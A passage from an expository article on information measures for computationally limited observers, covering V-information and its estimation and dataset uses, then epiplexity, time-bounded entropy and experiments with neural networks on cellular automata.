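| 0, 0 | 0 | −w₀ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₀ + w₂ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₀ + w₁ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | −w₀ − w₁ − w₂ |

The four margins add up to zero whatever the weights are, so a rule that does better on some rows must do worse on others. The loss on a row with margin m is log₂(1 + e⁻ᵐ). This curve bends upwards, so the average loss is at least the loss at the average margin of zero, which is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Setting all the weights to zero gives even odds and reaches this minimum. H_V(Y|X) is therefore 1 bit, and the V-information is 0.

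Now a computer calculates c, the XOR of a and b, and supplies it as a third input. A rule with the score 20c − 10 has a margin of 10 on every row and a loss of less than 0.0001 bits. Larger weights bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the V-information is 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit both before and after c is added, because a and b already determine y.

The result is the same if the computer overwrites a with c and leaves b alone. The rules then still have two inputs and three weights, so the rise in V-information doesn't depend on enlarging the family with a third input. Overwriting a loses no information, since the XOR of c and b is a. The step is also its own inverse, so applying it again restores the original bits and lowers the V-information from 1 bit back to 0.

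Whether processing can raise V-information depends on the choice of V. Neural networks with a few hidden units can compute XOR, so for that family the V-information is 1 bit from the start and the extra input adds nothing. More generally, processing by a function t cannot raise V-information if, for every rule in V, the family also contains the rule that applies t first and then applies the original rule to the result, because the copying argument for the data-processing inequality still works.

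An experiment by Xu and colleagues shows a practical problem with this dependence. Some methods for fair machine learning transform personal records so that a predictor cannot recover a sensitive attribute such as race or gender. In effect, they minimise the V-information about that attribute for one family of predictors. On three standard datasets, the transformed records hid the attribute well from the kind of neural network used as the adversary in training, but other kinds of network usually extracted more information about it.

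### Decryption, image features and direction

Xu and colleagues' own examples are larger and less exact. The first is again encrypted messages. For programs that process natural language, a message encrypted with RSA has almost no V-information about a label such as its topic, but the decrypted message clearly has some. They don't say who supplies the key. The second is image recognition. A simple classifier does badly on raw pixels and well on the features a deep network computes from them, although the features have no more mutual information with the label than the pixels do.

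These are illustrations, and Xu and colleagues give no general theorem about when processing increases V-information or by how much. Finzi and colleagues observe that the 2020 paper does not explicitly prove that the data-processing inequality can fail for V-information. The XOR calculation proves this for one family, though writers disagree about whether to call it a "violation".

V-information is also asymmetric, unlike mutual information. If h is a one-way function and V contains all efficient rules, the rules in V can predict h(X) fully from X but can predict far less about X from h(X). Xu and colleagues tested whether this asymmetry could help put video frames in order. They used 20-frame videos of two moving digits, with an image-prediction network as V. V-information fell as frames got further apart, and an algorithm that linked the frames by their V-information recovered the right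 sequence. When the digits moved without randomness, every pair of frames had the same mutual information, so it could not be used to sort them. V-information still recovered the order of frames less than nine steps apart.

### Estimating it from data

In practice nobody knows the true distribution of X and Y, so both mutual information and V-information have to be estimated from samples. Mutual information is hard to estimate when the data have many dimensions. One popular estimator can't return more than the logarithm of the number of examples it compares at a time, so with 256 examples its estimate cannot exceed 8 bits. V-information is easier to estimate because the search covers only the rules in V.

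Xu and colleagues' main theorem bounds the error. Take N examples, find the rules in V with the lowest average loss on them, and call the resulting estimate Î_V. If the logarithm of every forecast lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ

|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4R_N + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N).

R_N is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how well its rules can match noise on N examples. A flexible family can match noise closely, so it needs more data before a good fit is evidence of a real pattern. The last term accounts for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. Both terms usually shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so halving the error takes four times as many examples.

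The guarantee can be weak at realistic sample sizes. With B equal to 5 bits, 95% confidence and 10,000 examples, the second term alone is about 0.27 bits, and reducing it to 0.027 bits takes a million examples. Actual errors are often much smaller, since the bound covers the worst case. A more serious gap is that the theorem assumes someone has found the best rule in V for the sample, which is routine for linear regression but not assured for a large neural network.

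### Scoring single examples

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, turned the measure into a tool for examining datasets. Their recipe trains two copies of a language model. One copy, g′, learns to predict the label from the text, and the other, g, learns to predict it from a blank. The pointwise V-information of an example with text x and label y is

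PVI(x→y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y).

If the blank model gives the right label a probability of one third and the model that sees the text gives it 90%, the example scores 1.43 bits. If the text instead lowers the probability to 10%, the score is −1.74 bits. The average score over examples held back from training estimates the V-information, and examples with very low scores are worth checking for wrong labels. In a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, Ethayarajh and colleagues judged several of the ten lowest-scoring examples to be mislabelled, including "Cynthia chewed."

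The same method can show which parts of the text a model relies on if we alter the text and retrain the model. The table gives average scores in bits for BERT, an early Google language model, on SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The task is to say whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

| Text supplied | Implies | Neither | Contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
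| Both sentences | 1.188 | 1.064 | 1.309 |
| Both, with the words shuffled | 1.130 | 0.984 | 1.224 |
| Second sentence only | 0.573 | 0.553 | 0.585 |
| First sentence only | 0.032 | −0.016 | −0.016 |
| Words common to both | 0.415 | 0.177 | 0.298 |

When the task is to judge how two sentences are related, the second sentence alone provides about half of the usable information, even though the answer depends on both. This is probably because the people who wrote the sentences had habits that revealed the answer. Word order hardly matters, though it ought to matter a great deal. In a dataset of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, the text contained 0.724 bits of usable information for BERT, and 0.490 bits remained after the researchers deleted everything except 50 potentially offensive words.

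How much these numbers depend on the model varies by dataset. Different models' scores for individual examples had correlations above 0.8 on SNLI, but only 0.4 to 0.65 on the grammar data. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) repeated the hate-speech analysis with another language model, DistilGPT2, and their own selection of offensive words. They measured 0.649 bits for the full text and 0.563 for the offensive words, so the words' share was 87%, compared with 68% in the earlier analysis. Both studies support the conclusion that a crude word filter could do most of the task, but the percentages also depend on the model and the words selected.

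Estimates of V-information also depend on when training stops. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models on SNLI for ten passes through the data. By the tenth pass the estimates were at their lowest, while accuracy was only slightly below its peak, because the models had begun to assign lower probability to the right answers before they began to predict wrong ones.

On average, a trained model cannot do better than the best rule in V, so poor training on the text makes the estimate of V-information too low, and poor training on the blanks makes it too high. These errors do not simply cancel out. Processing can therefore raise the estimate just by making a good rule easier to find. A network with 50 hidden units can compute whether 50 bits contain an odd number of ones, but ordinary training usually fails to discover how. For that network, adding the answer as an extra input would leave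 the V-information about the answer at 1 bit but raise the estimate from about 0 to about 1 bit.

### Choosing what to train on

Zhang and colleagues built a set of ten tests from these estimates. Each test compares a quantity of V-information with a small threshold, normally 0.01 bits. The quantities include the information in one feature of the input, the information in everything except that feature, and the information the whole input adds for a model that already has the feature. On SNLI, T5, another Google model, got 0.289 of the 0.969 available bits from the words common to both sentences.

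They then examined data that companies use to teach chatbots which of two answers people prefer. In a collection of 385,000 preferences from Reddit, the texts held only 0.117 bits about which answer people preferred. The difference in length alone held 0.066 bits. This may help explain why chatbots trained on such data give long answers. The researchers removed pairs in which one answer was more than twice as long as the other and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the rest. Its average answer shrank from 109 words to 57, and its accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.11 percentage points.

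Deleting examples with negative scores had mixed results. In a dataset about harmless answers, it cut 43,000 pairs to 35,000 and raised the trained model's accuracy from 60.4% to 64.6%, while deleting the same number at random gave 60.7%. In another dataset, it removed almost half of the pairs and accuracy barely changed. *Quality over Quantity* (2025) reports a gain of 0.8% from using the scores to order the training examples, and extends the method to Chinese.

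*Which data samples matter when training a quantum model?* (2026) applies the idea to a model that runs on 50 quantum bits, but reverses the preference, so that low-scoring examples are more likely to be kept. With 20% of the data, this selection matched or beat the alternatives on every dataset tested. The two approaches conflict less than they appear to, because the quantum scores come from untrained models with random settings. A low score before training marks an example that the model still has to learn, whereas a low score after training often marks one that the model could not learn or that has the wrong label. In both cases, the score measures how well a particular model predicts an example, which is only indirectly related to how much the model would learn from it.

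### Scans, networks and shop listings

Hospitals remove noise from medical scans because it helps the people who read them, yet by the data-processing inequality, removing noise cannot add mutual information about the diagnosis. V-information can rise under such processing, and Lu, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) proposed it as a measure of image quality for a stated class of readers in *Observer-usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric*. In simulated experiments with magnetic resonance images, V-information rose and fell with the standard measure of how well a reader separates scans with a signal from scans without one. It also still showed differences when the standard measure was close to its maximum. The standard measure depends only on how the reader ranks the scans, while V-information is based on log-loss, which also depends on how confident the reader is.

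*When Does Text Inform?* (2026) uses the linear special case to test whether written reports improve forecasts of a time series. It estimates the improvement as the R² of a regression on the past values and the text together, minus the R² of a regression on the past values alone. The result depends on the model that first converts the text into numbers, because a linear regression can use only the information that this model encodes linearly.

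Similarity scores for neural networks also depend on the choice of V. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) measured how well a rule from V can reconstruct the activity of one network layer from that of another, and took the worse of the two directions as the similarity score. They made 12,459 comparisons among layers of 58 image-recognition models. In every case the score was lowest when the rules could only rotate the data, higher when they could also rescale it, and highest when they could apply any linear map plus a shift. Two standard similarity measures, CKA and RSA, are not defined in terms of prediction, yet they closely tracked the score for rotation with rescaling (R² of 0.937 and 0.912). So a researcher who uses either measure to call two networks similar has in effect chosen a family V, perhaps without knowing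 it.

In the largest application so far, *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) asked whether sellers' texts have become easier for AI shopping assistants to act on. They collected over six million listings from the online marketplace Etsy and had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini select or pass on each one. They trained a smaller open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict these decisions with and without the text, separately for listings from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They balanced the decisions so that the maximum V-information was 1 bit.

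The older listings held 0.645 bits about the decision, and the newer ones held 0.143 bits more, which is 40% of the largest possible increase. Adjusting for price, reviews and similar factors reduced the rise to 0.117 bits. Descriptions of prescription drugs, which follow fixed templates, showed no change over the same period. For human readers, a survey found a change of −0.015 bits, which is within the margin of error.

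This rise only partly reflects processing. Sellers know their products and can watch what sells, so a new listing may contain facts that no computation on an old one would produce. In one check that comes closer to testing processing alone, Frey and Ethayarajh had GPT-5-mini reword the old listings while keeping their factual content, and the V-information rose by just 0.018 bits. They also say that their data cannot show what caused the change, and that nothing guarantees their training found the best predictor.

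### The best rule and the rule in use

V-information describes the best rule in a family, but an actual forecaster may be using a much worse one. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes two systems that receive a signal with 1 bit of V-information about a yes-or-no question. One always answers correctly, and the other is wrong half the time. Restricting the second system's family to rules that ignore the signal would reduce its V-information to zero, but that requires already knowing how the system behaves.

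Finzi and colleagues raise the related objection that V limits the work of using a rule but not the work of finding it. A program that prints the two prime factors of RSA-896 is short and fast. Any reasonable family of programs contained it long before September 2026, although nobody could have identified it. For that one number, the V-entropy of the factors was therefore already zero before Weis found them, as was their Shannon entropy. Finzi and colleagues think limiting the amount of training data could fix this, but they prefer a single limit on computing time that covers both finding a model and using it.

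## How does epiplexity separate learnable structure from apparent randomness?

Pseudoentropy and V-information measure how well a limited forecaster can predict, but not how much it must learn to do so. In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure of that learned information, epiplexity (from "epistemic complexity"). It is the length in bits of the best model of the data that runs within a given time. A separate quantity, time-bounded entropy, measures what that model fails to predict.

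### A description in two parts

Epiplexity builds on the minimum description length principle, which goes back to work by Jorma Rissanen in the 1970s. To send data x to someone, first send a model H, then send the data in a code designed for that model. If the model takes L(H) bits to write down, the total length is

L(H) + log₂ 1/P(x|H),

and the principle recommends the model with the smallest total. A more detailed model usually shortens the second part but lengthens the first, so a detail belongs in the model only if it saves more bits than it costs.

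The scrambled copy, which pseudoentropy did not distinguish from a plain one, is a simple example. Each 1,000-bit string gives the results of 500 coin tosses, then repeats them in a fixed scrambled order. One model treats every bit as a coin toss and takes almost no space to write down. Another includes a list of the 500 positions, so it predicts the second half of each string perfectly. There are 500! possible orders, so the list takes log₂ 500!, or about 3,767 bits. The table gives the total lengths in bits, leaving out the small fixed part of each program.

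| Number of strings | All coin tosses | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4,267 |
| 8 | 8,000 | 7,767 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 53,767 |

Including the list makes the total code longer for a single string, but starts to make it shorter at about eight strings. The amount of structure a two-part code captures therefore depends on the amount of data. Finzi and colleagues let X stand for a whole dataset, not one example, and they expect epiplexity to grow with the size of the dataset.

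### The definition

Finzi and colleagues change the classical scheme in two ways. They average over all the datasets that a source might produce, and they limit the model's running time. A model here is a program P that can do two jobs within T(n) steps, where n is the length of the data in bits. It can compute the probability that it gives to any particular string, and it can draw random strings with those same probabilities. Among all such programs, let P* be the one with the smallest value of

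|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is its average log-loss. If several programs tie, P* is the shortest. Then

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

S_T is the epiplexity of X and H_T is its time-bounded entropy. H_T is at least the Shannon entropy of X, because no forecast has a lower average log-loss. If T allows enough time to read the data, S_T + H_T is at most n + c, where c is a small constant, because the model that gives every string the same probability is then available.

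These bounds are enough to work out the simplest cases. For n coin tosses, H_T is at least n and H_T + S_T is at most n + c, so S_T is at most c. The source is as random as possible and contains almost nothing to learn. For a source that prints either 010101… or 101010… with equal chance, H_T and S_T are both small, because a few lines of code describe the pattern and one more bit specifies the first digit.

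Conditional epiplexity, S_T(Y|X), is the length of the best program for predicting Y when X is given. X can be a fixed string, such as a piece of code. *Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) describes a program that simulates financial crises. A learner who sees only the simulated prices may have to work out how margin calls, volatility and credit affect one another. For a learner who also has the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the same prices can be far lower.

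### Three models of one dataset

The following example is invented. A dataset of 10,000 bits begins with a random 100-bit starting state, and the other 9,900 bits record what a deterministic system does from there. Suppose only three models are worth considering:

- A uniform model gives all strings the same probability. It is 50 bits long, runs in 10⁵ steps and leaves a loss of 10,000 bits.
- A library of common patterns and how they interact is 2,000 bits long, runs in 10⁸ steps and leaves a loss of 4,000 bits.
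- An exact simulator is 200 bits long, runs in 10¹² steps and leaves only the 100 bits of the starting state.

| Time limit T | Best model | S_T | H_T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ steps | Uniform | 50 | 10,000 | 10,050 |
| 10⁸ steps | Pattern library | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| 10¹² steps | Exact simulator | 200 | 100 | 300 |

The total cannot rise as T grows, because every model that was available before is still available. Epiplexity can rise or fall, and here it goes from 50 to 2,000 and then down to 200. The observer in the middle row has to learn ten times as many bits as the system's laws contain, because it lacks the computing time to apply them. Finzi and colleagues consider the final drop unusual, and expect that with natural data and realistic amounts of computing, more time will reveal more structure.

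The example also shows a weakness of S_T, which can change greatly when program lengths change slightly. Suppose the library were 6,040 bits long. With a loss of 4,000 bits, its total would be 10,040 bits, just below the uniform model's 10,050, so the epiplexity at 10⁸ steps would be 6,040. If the library were 20 bits longer, the uniform model would have the smaller total, and the epiplexity would drop to 50. Changing the programming language can alter program lengths by that much. Such a change alters Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. The total S_T + H_T has similar protection if T leaves time for translation, but S_T alone does not, so a large epiplexity is only meaningful if the chosen model's total is well below that of any alternative.

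### Pseudorandom output

Let G be a pseudorandom generator with a k-bit seed and an n-bit output, and let ε be the largest advantage that any efficient test has against it. In their Theorem 9, Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to polynomial time,

H(G(seed)) > n − 2 − nε and S(G(seed)) ≤ c + nε.

In other words, the output has nearly the largest possible time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

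The proof turns any efficient model P into a test for each whole number t. The test accepts a string if P gives it a probability of at least 2^−(n−t), which means that P saves at least t bits compared with the uniform model. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2^(n−t) strings can pass, and a truly random string passes with probability at most 2^−t. The generator's output passes with probability at most 2^−t + ε, because otherwise the test would distinguish it from random strings. Summing these bounds over all t shows that P saves at most 2 + nε bits on average. Since S_T + H_T is at most n + c, the bound on epiplexity follows.

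Theorem 12 compares the output with the seed. The seed is k coin tosses, with a time-bounded entropy of about k, so the generator raises time-bounded entropy by at least n − k − nε − c. With a 256-bit seed and a million-bit output, the rise is nearly a million bits. Epiplexity is negligible before and after, so the increase counts as noise under these definitions.

### Why not just put a time limit on Kolmogorov complexity?

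The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity Kᵗ(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, is a simpler measure, but it does not capture the apparent randomness of the generator's output. The generator is a short, fast program, so the program and its seed together describe the output in about 256 bits.

| Source of a million bits | Shannon entropy | Average Kᵗ | H_T | S_T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
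| Coin tosses | 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | small |
| Generator with a random 256-bit seed | at most 256 | at most about 256 | about 1,000,000 | small |
| 0101… or 1010… | 1 | small | about 1 | small |

Kᵗ limits the time for unpacking a description but not the time for finding it, which here would mean recovering the seed.

Nandakumar, Pulari and colleagues (2024), in *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension*, show that this difference persists for infinite sequences. They compare two measures of how much information a sequence contains per bit. One is the length of the shortest fast program that outputs the first n bits, divided by n. The other is based on an efficient gambler who bets on each bit in turn while the house takes a cut, and depends on how large the cut can be while the gambler still wins without limit. A more predictable sequence allows a larger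 cut. The two measures agree for every sequence when computation is unlimited, and also when only memory is limited, to a polynomial amount. When time is limited to a polynomial amount, they differ if one-way functions exist, and the gap can be almost as large as the scale allows. Conversely, a gap of the kind they construct implies that some functions are hard to invert for infinitely many input lengths. The gambler's measure is more closely related to H_T, because betting on the next bit is a form of prediction.

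Another natural candidate is sophistication, a measure of structure from 1988, with a time limit added. Sophistication also uses a two-part description: a program p that halts on every input, and an input d that makes p print x. Together, p and d may be at most c bits longer than K(x). The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest p that meets these conditions. If p didn't have to halt on every input, it could be an interpreter that runs whatever program it receives, and all the structure could move into d.

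Sophistication has two problems even without a time limit. A complicated pattern counts as simple if a short program could produce it, even if the program would take an astronomically long time to run. A theorem by Gregory Chaitin also implies that, in any given formal system, nobody can prove that a specific string's sophistication exceeds a certain constant. Finzi and colleagues put that constant at no more than a few thousand bits in typical cases, though most long strings have far more Kolmogorov complexity than that.

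With a time limit, sophistication no longer separates structured strings from random ones. If Kᵗ(x) replaces K(x), p can be an interpreter that runs d for t steps and prints 0 if d has not finished. This program always halts, as the definition requires, and it works for every string x, with d as the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Once c is at least the interpreter's length, no string has a sophistication above that length.

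This trick doesn't work for epiplexity because its models have to compute probabilities. The interpreter with a clock defines a distribution that is quick to sample from, since you only have to choose a program at random, run it for t steps and print the result. But computing a string's probability means accounting for all the programs that print it. If one-way functions exist, no efficient program can do that, because it could then recognize a pseudorandom generator's output.

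### The order of prediction

The total Shannon entropy of two variables is the same whichever is predicted first. Total time-bounded entropy, like next-bit pseudoentropy, can depend on the order, and Theorem 13 proves this assuming one-way permutations exist. Let X be n random bits and let Y = f(X), where f is such a permutation. Each looks like n coin tosses on its own, but Y is easy to predict from X, while X is hard to predict from Y. Predicting Y first therefore gives a higher total, by more than any fixed multiple of log n once n is large enough.

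The guarantee is modest because the usual definition of a one-way function requires only that an efficient algorithm's chance of success be negligible. The proof converts that chance into bits, so a stronger assumption gives a larger gap. If no efficient algorithm could find X from Y with probability above 2⁻²⁰⁰, the gap would be about 200 bits.

This theorem depends on the requirement that a model can draw samples. Without it, a program could give a candidate x probability 1 if f(x) equals y and 0 otherwise. These probabilities are correct and easy to compute, and they would give zero loss. The requirement rules out this program because it has no fast way to produce an x from y alone. Time-bounded entropy therefore behaves like the cryptographers' guessing measures in this case, while HILL entropy is close to zero.

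Bayes' theorem requires the probability of a pair to be the same whichever element is predicted first. As a corollary, Finzi and colleagues prove that if an efficient model predicts in both orders and fits the easy direction of a one-way permutation well, its two probabilities must differ for at least one pair, by a factor that grows faster than any fixed power of n. These results concern unpredictability. Experiments on records of chess games suggest that the order of the data also changes how much structure a model learns, but this has not yet been proved.

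### A source with provable structure

None of the sources so far has much epiplexity, and it isn't obvious that any source does. Theorem 10 shows that if one-way functions exist, some sources have epiplexity S_T that grows at least in proportion to log n. This lower bound is tiny, since log₂ n is only about 40 for a dataset of a trillion bits.

The construction uses a pseudorandom function, a rule F_K with a secret key K, whose outputs no efficient test can distinguish from entries in a randomly filled table. The key is fixed and has m bits. The source draws m random bits x and outputs x followed by F_K(x), which is a little over 4m bits long. If m is 1,000, a model without the key has to encode everything as random, which takes about 5,000 bits. A model that contains the key needs 1,000 bits for the key and 1,000 for x, and F_K(x) can be computed from these. One would therefore expect an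 epiplexity of about 1,000 bits.

Finzi and colleagues prove that some key requires a model longer than log₂ m bits, which is 10 in this case. Any single short program can model the source well for only a negligible fraction of keys, since otherwise it would provide a test that exposes the pseudorandom function. There are at most 2m programs of up to log₂ m bits, so for most keys none of them models the source well. This argument can't rule out much longer programs, because a negligible fraction multiplied by a number of programs that grows exponentially with m need not be small. The bound is therefore logarithmic more because the assumption is weak than because of the source. If one assumed instead that no efficient test had an advantage above 2^(−m/3), the same count would rule out programs of almost m/3 bits.

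Two features of this source matter more than the size of the bound. First, computation did not create the structure, because the key was already part of the program that generates the data, and that program is at least as long as the best model, give or take a constant. Second, no efficient learner could extract the structure, because a learner who recovered the key from examples, or predicted F_K(x) without it, would break the pseudorandom function. Finzi and colleagues describe epiplexity as the structural information that a bounded observer can extract from data, but the formal definition uses the best program that runs in time T, whether or not anyone could find it.

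### The best program and the one a learner can find

In practice, the time limit that Finzi and colleagues use also covers the work of finding a model, which V-information leaves out. They estimate epiplexity by training neural networks and describing the training run compactly, so recovering the model from the description requires repeating the training within the limit. The definition also allows programs that already contain the finished model and so avoid this work, and it counts the length of those programs but not the effort of discovering them.

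For the prime factors of RSA-896, a program that contains the smaller prime needs about 448 bits to store it, while a program that treats the prime as random has a loss of about 448 bits. So if T is too small for a short program to do the factoring, S_T and H_T given the product add up to roughly 448 bits. This is more sensible than the V-entropy, which is zero. But the total did not change when the factors became known between 18 and 20 September 2026.

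The gap between what exists and what a learner can find can be much larger. *The program is still there* (2026) proves that if one-way functions exist, there are sources of N-bit strings where every string has a fast program of only about √N bits, but no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding even a program half as long as the string. For a million-bit string, a program of about 1,000 bits exists, but the algorithm would almost always fail to find one of even 500,000 bits. The proof again uses a successful algorithm as a test, here to distinguish these strings from truly random ones, which almost never have a program of half their length.

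One string of this kind is the million-bit output of a generator with a fixed, secret seed. Because the dataset never varies, the best program can include the seed, and S_T and H_T together are only slightly more than the seed's length. If the seed is random each time, Theorem 9 applies and H_T is about a million. A learner who receives the bits sees noise in both cases. So the definition matches what a learner sees only if X varies over enough possibilities, and choosing to treat a particular dataset as one draw from a random source affects the result.

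### Can computation create structure?

Finzi and colleagues head one of their proofs "Deterministic transformation can increase time bounded entropy and epiplexity", but the theorem under that heading concerns only entropy. For epiplexity they offer a conjecture, which they put in terms of a rule that they believe to be false. Under this "limited epiplexity increase" rule, a generating program G could never produce data whose epiplexity exceeds its own length by more than a constant:

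S_T₂(G(U_k)) ≤ |G| + c₁.

Here U_k stands for k random bits, and the observer's time limit T₂ is slightly longer than the generator G takes to run. Finzi and colleagues think that probably no choice of constants makes this true. If they are right, predicting the data can require a much longer program than producing them, even when the observer has enough time to run the generator.

Their reason is that producing data and predicting them can be different tasks. They borrow the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's example of a murder mystery that names the culprit near the end. To predict the name, a reader has to work it out from the clues, but the novelist could choose the murderer first and then plant the clues. In a more mathematical version, a source draws a random string, computes a function of it, and publishes the result along with all but h bits of the string. A good predictor has to infer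 the missing bits, which the generating program never has to do.

An observer with unlimited time can try all 2^h possibilities with only a few extra lines of code, so a function and its inverse have nearly the same Kolmogorov complexity. An observer with less time needs a faster method, if one exists, and has to store it in the model. Finzi and colleagues argue that no single method is likely to work for every such problem, so the extra length should have no fixed limit. Their argument is plausible and fits their experiments, but it is not a proof. The counting in Theorem 10 doesn't easily extend to a proof, because it needs more possible sources than there are short programs, and naming one of those sources generally takes more bits than the count can rule out.

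Mathematics may have more structure for an observer with limited time than for one with unlimited time. The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* considers all the theorems that the proof-checking program Lean accepts. A short program can generate them by listing every possible text and keeping the ones that pass, so the structure is small when time is unlimited. A predictor with limited time would probably do better with a long program that stores frequently used lemmas and methods, though nobody has ruled out a short, fast alternative.

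Finzi and colleagues also define a kind of emergence, this time for an observer who is too slow to run the process. Let Φ be a rule that updates the state of a system, and let X be a random starting state of n bits. One observer has a time limit T₁ and the other a limit T₂ that grows much faster with n. The system is "epiplexity-emergent" if, as n grows,

S_T₁(Φ(X)|X) − S_T₂(Φ(X)|X) stays bounded, but

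S_T₁(Φᵏ(X)|X) − S_T₂(Φᵏ(X)|X) grows without limit,

where Φᵏ means k steps of the rule and k may depend on n. Both observers can describe a single step about equally briefly. Over many steps, the faster one can still apply the rule again and again, while the slower one needs an ever larger stock of other knowledge. The pattern library and the exact simulator in the invented example differ in this way, by 1,800 bits.

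Finzi and colleagues' main candidate for a system that meets their definition is Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die at each step according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Stable blocks, blinking shapes and moving "gliders" appear. Someone who lacks the computing power to simulate every step can still make predictions by learning these shapes and what happens when they collide, and a larger board has more of them to learn. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets their definition, and they expect a proof to be difficult because small changes to the rule can destroy the behaviour. Their evidence that such systems exist comes from training neural networks on a simpler, one-dimensional system.

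Later papers have mostly used the definition. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adopts it unchanged, and Noguer i Alonso proves for a financial version that equal entropy does not imply equal epiplexity and that more computation does not necessarily raise it. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) write that the original paper "establishes that epiplexity can be created by computation". This claim is stronger than the original paper's theorems, although two members of the group also worked on that paper. Su and colleagues choose and generate training data by maximizing a quantity that is easier to compute than epiplexity, and they leave proving that this maximizes epiplexity itself to future work.

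## What do the experiments on created structure show?

Finzi and colleagues had no proof that deterministic computation can create structure, so they looked for experimental evidence. They generated data with simple programs, trained neural networks on it, and used two methods to estimate how many bits of structure the networks had learned. Neither method measures epiplexity exactly as defined.

### Measuring what a network has learned

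Nobody can search through all the programs that run within time T, so Finzi and colleagues consider only neural networks, mostly small transformers, the type of network behind language models. A list of a network's weights could serve as the program, but it is usually far too long. At 32 bits per weight, a network with 100 million weights takes 3.2 billion bits to store, even if the weights are still random. Both methods therefore describe the training run instead, which anyone can repeat to reproduce the weights.

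Prequential coding dates from 1984. Imagine a sender and a receiver who start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first piece of training data using the network's predictions, at a cost equal to the log-loss. Both then train their networks on that piece, which keeps the networks identical, and move on to the next. By the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained network. To estimate the network's share of the bits, subtract what the same data would have cost under the final network:

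estimate = sum over all tokens of (loss when first seen − loss under the final network).

A token is one symbol of the data, such as a letter, a word fragment or a pixel. The estimate is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. Suppose the loss on some text averages 5 bits per token over the first million tokens, then 3, 2.5, 2.2 and 2 bits over the next four million, and ends at 2. The estimate is 3 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0, or 4.7 million bits. For coin tosses, the loss never falls, so the estimate is zero. For a simple repeating pattern, the loss might drop from 8 bits to almost zero within a thousand tokens, which gives at most 8,000 bits.

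Finzi and colleagues give two reasons why this method is not rigorous. First, both code lengths are only upper bounds on the shortest possible ones, so their difference can be too large or too small. If the shortest lengths are 100 and 90 bits and the bounds are 105 and 98, the method gives 7 bits instead of 10. Second, the subtraction relies on a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores running time. The theorem implies that a program of about the right length exists, but that program might take far longer than T to run.

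Requential coding avoids the subtraction. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in full. A teacher network trains on the real data, and a student network trains on samples that follow the teacher's predictions. The sender and receiver hold identical students and the same random seed, so both can generate the same numbered list of candidate samples from the student. The sender also has the teacher, and chooses candidates so that the chosen samples follow the teacher's probabilities. For each chosen sample, the sender transmits only its number, and both sides train their students on it. The receiver can therefore rebuild the student without the teacher or the real data.

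The number takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student, which is the extra log-loss from using the student's forecast when the teacher's is true. If the teacher gives heads a probability of 75% and the student gives it 50%, the divergence is 0.189 bits per toss, whereas encoding one particular toss with the student's forecast takes 1 bit. Once the student also gives heads 75%, the divergence is zero, even though the tosses are still unpredictable. Adding up the divergences over the whole run, plus a few bits of overhead per batch, gives the length of a working code for the student.

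In practice, researchers sample directly from the teacher and add up the divergences without sending anything, because finding the right candidate can take about 2ᵏ attempts when the divergence for a batch is k bits. Qiu and colleagues estimate that this takes 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training and twice the memory. Finzi and colleagues had described the method as 2 to 10 times slower than prequential coding, which needs only the loss curve of an ordinary training run. Prequential estimates are typically several times larger than this method's, but the two methods often rank datasets similarly.

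For each time limit T, Finzi and colleagues trained networks of many sizes and kept the one with the smallest total of model bits and remaining loss. Training N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and running the finished network on a dataset of M tokens takes 2NM, so a network qualifies only if 6ND + 2NM is at most T. Requential coding gives an upper bound on the total, but not a strict bound on epiplexity, because the program with the smallest total might contain a longer model and leave less loss. The code also never gets shorter during training, even if the network forgets some of what it learned.

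### Three simple rules

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once. The next value of a cell depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues compared three of them:

- Under rule 15, a cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value.
- Under rule 30, a cell takes its left neighbour's value, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1.
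- Under rule 54, a cell reverses its own value if at least one neighbour is 1.

The networks saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The dataset contained 100 million output cells.

| Rule | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly reaches its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Does not fall | Highest possible | Almost none |
| 54 | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

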